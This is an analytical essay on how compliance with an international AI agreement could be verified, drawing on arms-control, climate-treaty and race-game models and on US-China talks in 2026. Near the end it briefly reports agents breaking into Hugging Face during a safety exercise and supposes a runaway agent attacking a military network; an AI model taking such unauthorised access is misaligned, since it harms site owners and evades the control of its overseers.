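In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to check for underground explosions. Seismic instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

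Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. To deter cheating, it must be likely enough to detect violations, and detect them early enough for the other parties to respond.

### How likely detection has to be

Let G be what a party gains from cheating undetected, P what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they do. On average, cheating brings the party (1 − p)G − pP. It does better to comply when this is less than zero, which means

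p > G / (G + P).

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Loss if caught (P) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | More than 50% |
| 90 | 10 | More than 90% |
| 90 | 90 | More than 50% |

If the gain from cheating, G, increases, checking must improve unless the penalty grows too. Many people expect advanced AI to bring great wealth and military power, so G could be very large.

The formula assumes that a cheater loses its gain when caught. If it keeps the gain and suffers only the penalty, the condition becomes p > G/P. With a gain of 90 and a penalty of 10, p would have to exceed 9, so no amount of checking is enough. Syria's use of chemical weapons comes close to this case, because inspectors detected the violations but the penalty was small. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violations that included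 using such weapons, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the UN Security Council, as Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*.

False alarms matter too. If inspectors check 1,000 large computing jobs a year and one breaks the rules, wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others will produce about ten false alarms. Even with a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation, only about one alarm in twelve will be real. Inspectors should therefore investigate an alarm further before anyone imposes a penalty.

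Mathematicians have studied how to check compliance since the Cold War, using models called "inspection games". *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic version in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, and the other side can count the visits. With one visit for two years, an inspector who always goes in the first year leaves the second unguarded. If catching a violation helps the inspector as much as missing one hurts, the inspector should go in the first year with a probability of one third, and otherwise save the visit for the second.

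Real governments can't estimate these numbers with any confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, calls its own deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects the effect to grow with its ability to detect violations.

### How soon it has to come

The IAEA also defines a "detection time", the longest that may pass between the diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors compare this with the "conversion time", how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. If they discover the diversion after the conversion, it may be too late to stop the weapon.

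*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, a country secretly breaks an agreement, and its rival has a limited window in which to find out. If checks produce m findings a month on average and the window lasts w months, then

chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−mw).

With a 12-month window and the paper's assumed gains and losses, a detection chance of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. That requires only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. In the simple formula above, 32 per cent would be enough if the penalty were a little over twice the gain.

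This is encouraging, but 32 per cent is only the point at which cheating stops being worthwhile. A country that cheats anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that success rate to 10 per cent, the checks would have to produce six times as many findings.

The checks are also less likely to work in time if the window is shorter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a window of the same length, the same checks would have only a 20 per cent chance. Raising that back to 32 per cent would require a finding every 18 months instead of every 31.

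Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Inspectors therefore get some warning when a developer has to build a new one, but a developer that already has the chips needs only the weeks or months that training takes. Daley argues that checks provide "information, not a warning" if they find a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, so he wants monitoring to continue during training.

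### How governments check emissions

Governments calculate most of their countries' carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the amount of each activity by an emission factor, rather than measuring the emissions directly. Burning a tonne of typical power-station coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes of it emits about 24 million tonnes. The method works well for fossil fuels because mines, ports and tax offices keep records of them.

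Under the Paris Agreement, governments put these calculations into national inventories and, since the end of 2024, report them every two years, with more flexible rules for developing countries. Expert reviewers can point out mistakes and recommend improvements, but they can't punish anyone. The newest figures in a report are usually about two years old.

The margin of error depends heavily on the source. The 2022 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave these ranges for global emissions.

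| Emissions | Margin of error (90% range) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry | ±8% |
| Methane | ±30% |
| Nitrous oxide | ±60% |
| Carbon dioxide from land use and forests | ±70% |

Emissions from land use are hard to check because scientists have to estimate how much carbon trees and soil held before and after a change, and decide how much of a forest's growth to credit to people.

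An inventory with an 8 per cent margin of error can still be used to check a cut of 5 per cent, the Kyoto average, if the error stays about the same from year to year. If a country's emissions fall from 100 to 95 and its inventory is always 8 per cent too high, it reports a fall from 108 to 102.6, which is still 5 per cent. The trend is less reliable when the error changes. In 2015, for example, China revised its statistics and raised its figures for coal use in some earlier years by as much as 17 per cent.

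Measurements of the air provide an independent check. Some satellites detect greenhouse gases by the wavelengths of sunlight they absorb. This works well for large methane leaks but is harder for carbon dioxide, because even a big power station adds little to the amount already in the air above it. On the ground, scientists sample the air and use weather models to work out where the gases came from. Britain and Switzerland compare such estimates with their inventories. The same approach exposed the illegal CFC-11 in eastern China, which was easier to trace because that gas has no natural sources. Plants and soils absorb and release far more carbon dioxide than people emit.

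Climate treaties can tolerate these delays and errors because the harm is cumulative. If reviewers discover two years later that a country emitted 10 million tonnes too much, the country can still undo most of the damage by cutting an extra 10 million tonnes. No similar correction is possible once a dangerous AI model's parameters have spread.

### What outsiders can see of AI

An AI inspector would have to establish more than an emissions reviewer does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four claims:

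- Developers really did the computing work they declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips.

The system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government planning to cheat can choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation of each of the first three claims but only a 30 per cent chance for the fourth, that government's risk of being caught is about 30 per cent.

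Chips are the easiest place to start. Besides the chokepoints at TSMC and ASML, only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the special memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave a few factories. Older chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Its list of specific data centres covers only 15 per cent, although it was looking for large sites, not every site.

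Satellite images can also reveal large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because permits and company statements are not enough by themselves. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They base that figure on a single study. They add that inspectors could not rule out a site several times larger if a state deliberately hid it.

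Whether that is good enough depends on how strict the rule is. If each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach a compute cap of 10²⁷ operations, which two of the proposals in the same study recommend. They would reach a cap of 10²⁵ in about a month. Satellites could therefore do much of the checking for a high cap, but a low one would need inspections and better records of who owns the chips.

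Staff may be the best source of evidence that a country is breaking an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements and how countries broke them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal system of inspection, and in 1973 began a secret weapons programme that employed over 50,000 people. Western governments learned its true extent only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors followed up. People inside or close to a programme can know its purpose, which a satellite image doesn't show. But the Soviet scientist defected sixteen years after the programme began, and a delay that long would be far too long for AI.

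Other things are very hard to observe. A researcher can carry a better training method in their head. Copies of a model's parameters fit on ordinary storage devices and give off no signal. The same chips can run a banned experiment, a shopping website or a weather forecast.

Even when a chip is accounted for, it may be unclear who is using it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The rental was legal at the time, but anyone counting chips by country would have recorded them all as Japanese.

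### What exists and what is still a prototype

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check whether states are complying with an agreement. Three depend on technology: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually be enough on its own, but that states could get around the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress.

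*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, taken to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes training from other work using readings that chips already produce, and tests the method against operators who try to defeat it. These are useful laboratory results, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a data centre with 100,000 chips run by a government that wanted to cheat.

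*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic of a group of chips so that both sides could check it later. Methods for checking compliance with rules on research itself are at an even earlier stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including ways to monitor organisations that do high-risk work.

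| Method | What it could show | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Production and sales records | Who owns most chips | In use by researchers, without treaty powers |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a site has and how staff use it | Proven for nuclear and chemical weapons, untried in an AI treaty |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false reports and the purpose of work | Used in other fields, could start soon |
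| Security features in chips | A signed record of what a chip did | On sale, but probably not secure enough against states |
| Current sensors and chip readings | Whether a chip is training a model | Prototype |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Design |
| Checks on research | Whether staff are developing banned methods | Proposal |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Such access has strong precedents. Under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors could stay at certain facilities around the clock and examine every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. When one member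 state requests a challenge inspection of another, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can start it at 12 hours' notice. Inspecting an AI data centre would be harder than looking for missiles, though, because a banned computation looks like any other from the outside.

### Why a compute cap weakens

A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive over time because better training methods let developers build better models with the same compute. A limit on carbon dioxide emissions doesn't weaken in this way, since a tonne will warm the planet in 2030 about as much as it does today. Researchers measure the gains from better methods in effective compute, the amount that a developer using the old methods would need to build an equally good model. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap allows r^t times as much effective compute after t years.

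The table also shows how many chips a developer would then need for a training run that once took 100,000, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed cap after three years | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 12,500 |
| 3 times | 27 times | About 3,700 |
| 6 times | 216 times | About 460 |

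If the number of chips needed for the run fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below 10,000 after little more than two years. The cap would then be weaker, and satellites could no longer be relied on to reveal the site.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At those rates, a three-year-old cap could allow from 6 to almost 150 times its original effective compute. They measured performance by how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities. A treaty could also change the rate. A cap might prevent the large experiments in which developers test many new methods, but it would also give them a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute.

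Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up. With a threefold gain each year, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ within three years. It would then cover many more organisations and much smaller data centres, which are harder to find.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on compute probably can't prevent a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that people can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If that work took longer than expected, governments could also limit chip production, at a high economic cost. If they are right, a compute cap mainly delays a capability, and the delay is shorter the faster methods improve.

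### Inspection and secrets

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the inspections that show whether a country is complying can also show a rival how to defeat it in a war.

Emissions accounting seldom has this problem. Most governments publish figures on fuel use anyway, and knowing how much coal a rival burns has little military use. Countries can still withhold details that would expose a company's business, they need not report their armed forces' emissions in full, and China resisted outside review at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference on grounds of sovereignty. But none of these secrets is as valuable as the parameters of a frontier model, which a thief could use almost immediately.

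To confirm the size of a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how a company trains its best models, which data centres work for the armed forces and how quickly the country could expand its computing power in a crisis. Better analysis increases this risk, because software that finds violations in the data can also find secrets. Daley describes a loop in which the inspected country restricts access, which creates more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access.

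Secrecy can rule out an agreement that both sides want. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 units to each country, each inspection exposes secrets worth 1 unit, and deterring a cheater takes seven inspections a year. Neither country will accept more than five, so they make no deal, even though both would prefer restraint to a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* reaches the same result more generally. Faster detection can help and still do one party more harm than the agreement is worth to it.

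Opponents can also use the remaining doubt to block a treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to inspect for biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues cite concern about companies' confidential information and an American ambassador's complaint that a country could still hide significant work at sites it did not have to declare.

A chip feature called Confidential Computing could ease this conflict. It lets two parties agree on a program, give it encrypted data and receive only its answer. An inspector could learn that a model passed a safety test without seeing its parameters. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions. That risk may be acceptable in a trial between partners, but not between the United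 States and China.

The secrecy objection is strongest now because the checking methods that reveal the least confidential information are the least ready. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on inspectors and staff, which would reveal more. If they waited for better technology, the training runs they had to check would be smaller and less visible by the time it arrived.

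Rivals can, however, start testing verification equipment together before they agree on a treaty. After the failure of 1963, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and diplomats later built their work into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley proposes similar joint testing for AI, in much shorter rounds. Experts from both sides would measure what each method detects, how quickly, and what else it reveals.

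## How few developers and strong rivalry change the incentives

Inspectors can only check countries that have joined an agreement, so the number that would have to join matters. On this count, an agreement looks easier for AI than for the climate. The G20 countries produce about three quarters of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, The Straits Times reports, and those emissions come from many millions of power stations, vehicles, farms and boilers. Frontier AI comes from a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. India, Russia and Brazil are major emitters, but Perlo thinks they are unlikely to become equally important in AI.

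A small group can find it easier to cooperate, but rivalry within the group can cancel that advantage.

### Who would have to agree

Chip production is the most concentrated part of the industry. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Much of the rest comes from chips Google and Amazon designed for themselves.

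Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated, and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute that chip companies have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

China has about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute, measured by the electricity its chips can draw. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China's share will rise to about 15 per cent, while Europe will have 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States will have 11 per cent. That would leave the United States with about 69 per cent. The United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg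 made from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Two governments could therefore regulate almost every frontier developer, and a few more, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could help them control the supply of chips.

These shares show who has most of the compute, but a newcomer needs only enough for a large training run. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so a run on 100,000 of them would use about 0.6 per cent of the total. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, although their share may grow. The cost of chips, the skill needed to use them and, for some countries, export controls keep the number of frontier developers small.

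### Why a small group can cooperate

No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty lasts only if its members do better inside than outside. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of these treaties. In both, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource.

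*Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) sets out a simple model from Barrett's later work. Each of 100 identical countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 2.5 units, and each cut gives every country, including the one making it, 1 unit of benefit. No country will cut alone, because it would pay 2.5 to get 1. Countries that sign a treaty choose whatever is best for the members as a group. Two members would each pay 2.5 to get 2, so they would not cut either. With three members, each pays 2.5 to get 3, so they cut.

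| Members of the treaty | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (no cuts) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 97.5 | – |

The treaty is stable with three members. If one of them left, the other two would stop cutting and the one that left would lose its gain of 0.5 units. A fourth country would gain 1.5 units by joining, but it already gains 3 by staying out. All 100 countries would be far better off if everyone cut, yet the stable treaty produces a total gain of only 292.5 units out of a possible 9,750, or 3 per cent.

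If the world had only three countries, the same treaty would include all of them and none would free ride. Having few countries can prevent free riding because each member knows that the treaty would collapse if it left.

Game theorists have shown that any number of sufficiently patient players can cooperate if they deal with one another repeatedly and can punish cheating. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) argues that this result may not extend to large groups of countries, because governments can always renegotiate and so will carry out a punishment only if they gain from doing so.

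Suppose a country that cheats has to make amends by cutting emissions alone for one period while the others stop. In a group of three, the two punishing countries each get 1 unit from the cheater's cut. They would get only 0.5 each if they forgave the cheater and everyone resumed cutting at once, so they have a reason to punish. In a group of four, punishing still brings each country 1 unit but forgiving brings 1.5, so the others would rather forgive, and a country thinking of cheating knows this.

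In this model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, but three sometimes cannot. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls this a "huge qualitative difference". The number of countries that can cooperate depends on the costs and benefits. If a cut cost 149 units instead of 2.5, as many as 150 countries could cooperate, but each would gain only 1 unit. Barrett concludes that it is easiest to keep many countries in a treaty when there is little to gain.

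Lowering the cost of cutting emissions can make a treaty smaller. In Barrett's model, if the cost falls from 2.5 to 1.5, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so no third country will join and the total gain drops from 292.5 to 197. In Hale's catalytic cooperation, by contrast, lower costs bring in more countries. But in Barrett's model too, every country would cut emissions without a treaty if the cost fell below 1.

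Karp and Simon show that this pessimism depends on economists' usual assumption that the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or increasing rate. That need not be true when a country can switch technologies, for example from coal to gas and then to solar power. Without the assumption, a stable treaty can have any number of members. They also cite laboratory experiments that give only moderate support to the prediction that few will join.

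The model also assumes that all countries are identical and that each can see what the others do. Neither is true of AI, since the United States is ahead and governments might not detect cheating. Still, if restraint on AI were a free-riding problem of this kind, the United States and China would be about as well placed to solve it as any group could be.

### When restraint helps the rival

A free rider on a climate treaty wants the members to cut emissions as much as possible because it benefits from the cooler climate. A rival in an AI race also wants the others to hold back, but so that it can overtake them. If the first country to build a very powerful AI gained a lasting military or economic lead, restraint would harm the country that held back by handing that lead to its rival.

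*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works properly equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work properly, it causes a disaster.

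A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by an amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth e × s to it, where s is the level of safety, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is a more dangerous AI in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams that happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

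s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if the result is more than 1. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
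| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and greater enmity both make the race more dangerous in every column. For example, with two teams, when nobody knows either team's skill, increasing the enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent.

Surprisingly, information about the teams' skill adds to the danger. When every team knows every team's skill, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, even its own, because no team can then adjust its safety level to its position. But the risk can be higher when each team knows only its own skill than when every team knows everyone's, as the table shows for an enmity of 0.5. This happens because a team that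 knows it is weak cuts corners even when its rivals are much weaker.

Adding teams occasionally reduces the risk. If skill matters much more than taking risks, and teams know only their own skill, only the weakest teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five.

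The percentages depend on invented scales, so they are useful for comparing situations but not for making predictions. But the point about information creates a difficulty for treaties. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to the case of total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today developers can compare their models on public tests within days of a release. They would learn still more about one another from inspections. That would help while an agreement lasted, but if it collapsed, everyone would know exactly how close the race was.

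Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. They put more hope in reducing enmity, through shared discoveries and joint projects, and in persuading teams to merge. They also suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than they would be if each acted alone. But in their model, teams can choose how carefully to race and have no option to stay out of the race.

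### When both sides prefer restraint

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4 units. If either races, there is some chance of a disaster in which each loses 20. Without a disaster, the winner of the race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for A.

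| What the countries do | Result for A if the chance of disaster is 10% | Result for A if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Only A races | 7 | 1 |
| Both race | −2 | −6 |
| Only the rival races | −11 | −13 |

When the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, A does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get −2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties to survive.

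At 30 per cent, A still races if its rival does, but it prefers to hold back if the rival holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither side wants to cheat, so an agreement mainly has to convince each of them that the other will keep it. A's preference changes at 20 per cent, where racing alone is worth as much to it as mutual restraint.

Trust is still necessary above that point. If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, A should hold back only if it is more than 70 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 50 per cent, it needs to be only about 36 per cent sure. Governments that fear the technology more can therefore cooperate with less trust in each other.

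The incentive to race depends on the value of winning as much as on the danger. If winning were worth 5 units instead of 10, A would prefer mutual restraint once the chance of disaster exceeded 4 per cent. A government that expects its rival to catch up within months has less reason to race than one that expects permanent dominance.

To hold back, a government has to believe that advanced AI would be dangerous even if its own companies built it. If American officials put the chance of disaster at 30 per cent for a Chinese system but only 5 per cent for an American one, racing alone looks worth 8.5 units to them, and they will race. Chinese officials could just as sincerely believe the opposite, and then warnings about the danger would make both sides hurry.

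The two sides also need to know that they agree. If A thinks the chance of disaster is 30 per cent but its rival thinks it is 10 per cent, the rival will race, and A will race in response.

Shared fear can make governments accept more demanding agreements, as it did with nuclear weapons. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly saw at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war. He argues that strong beliefs about the danger led countries to accept international inspections that they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. He assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would be about as worried as governments were about nuclear war in the 1960s. That assumption is reasonable for a study of how such a treaty might end, but it is harder to know whether governments will become that worried. The incident channel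 between the United States and China suggests that both governments fear accidents, but it doesn't show that either would regard winning the AI race as a disaster.

Threshold harm also changes how the number of countries affects an agreement. In Barrett's example, a country can benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. If a single racer is enough to cause a disaster, no country that fears the disaster can free ride, because its own racing would destroy the safety it wants. But one country that doesn't share the fear can ruin the agreement. A small group helps because it has fewer members that might fail to hold back. If each country able to race has an independent 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent with two countries and 60 per cent with ten.

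### How long the few stay few

Open-weight models are the most visible threat to keeping the group of developers small, since anyone with the hardware can build on them. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of capabilities, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the gap at three months and 7 points, so there is little sign that it is closing.

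How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

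A lag of four months also means only that open-weight developers have matched a model from four months ago, not that they are four months from the best model of the day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

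Finke uses an estimate that puts China about seven months behind the United States. But the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6, came from the Chinese company Moonshot, and China can't be further behind than its own best open-weight model on the same test at the same time. The four-month estimate for open-weight models and the seven-month estimate for China must therefore cover different periods or use different methods, and neither is precise.

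Developers also need less compute than before to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used roughly 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have been unusually wasteful with compute. Even so, a compute cap of 10²⁵ operations would not have stopped Moonshot from training a model that good. Stanford HAI reports that an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, also does about as well as Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this largely by selecting and cleaning their data more carefully.

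Followers also save money by copying the leaders, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Because they depend on the leaders, they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped.

What a partial agreement can achieve depends heavily on how much outsiders slow down. Suppose its members could build a dangerous capability in 24 months but agree not to. An outsider seven months behind that keeps the members' old pace will build it in 31 months, so the agreement will have delayed the capability by only seven months.

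| Outsider's pace | Months gained if it is 4 months behind | Months gained if it is 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 7 |
| A quarter slower | 13 | 17 |
| Half as fast | 32 | 38 |

Halving an outsider's pace of development gives an agreement far more time than the outsider's initial lag does. The most obvious way to slow an outsider is to limit its access to chips, so the concentration of chip making may matter more to an agreement than the current lead in models.

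An agreement without China would probably achieve little. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, several developers close to the frontier and its own chipmaker, Huawei. American export controls already restrict China's supply of chips, so an agreement among America's allies would have less left to restrict. If both China and the United States joined, the countries outside the agreement would have far fewer chips and less experience, but they could still start from models that Chinese and American companies have already published.

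Even that agreement would gradually cover a smaller share of those able to build what it forbids. A treaty would forbid some particular capability, and the cost of reaching a fixed level keeps falling, though the frontier may stay expensive because leading developers keep spending more on each new model. With the threefold yearly gain from the earlier example, a run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,700 in three years. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the data centre, the price would drop from $4 billion to about $150 million, which many companies and governments could afford. In Barrett's example, adding a fourth country is enough to turn a treaty that includes everyone into one with a free rider.

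Finke expects members to worry from the beginning about being overtaken by an outsider. He imagines one that was far behind but has bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. He would let members withdraw in such extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took. This protection might persuade them to join. But one newcomer could then restart the race among all the members, so they would have a strong reason to bring it into the treaty or cut off its supply of chips first.

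On these assumptions, an agreement between the United States and China that also controlled chip exports might cover everyone who mattered for two or three years. Slower progress in training methods would extend that period, and a large leak of chips or model parameters would shorten it.

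## What a late agreement on AI could still change

By December 2026 the United States and China, which host nearly every frontier developer, had agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither had agreed to limit what its developers may train.

### What governments have agreed

The two governments announced their dialogue on AI at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. They describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version keeps "AI". China's foreign ministry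 said only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

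How often the two governments use the channel will depend on that definition. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Washington might have had to tell Beijing about that incident under Triolo's definition, but probably not under Chan's.

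Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then technical staff to run the channel.

A working communication channel between governments would mostly reduce harm, because they would use it after something had gone wrong. It could shape the outcome in one important case, where a runaway AI agent attacked another country's military network and that country's government thought the attack was deliberate. A quick and believable explanation might then prevent a war.

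Bessent described wider aims in a speech on 10 November. The US and China also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). Shared tests could matter more than a hotline in the long run, because governments can't agree to restrict dangerous models until they agree on how to recognise them.

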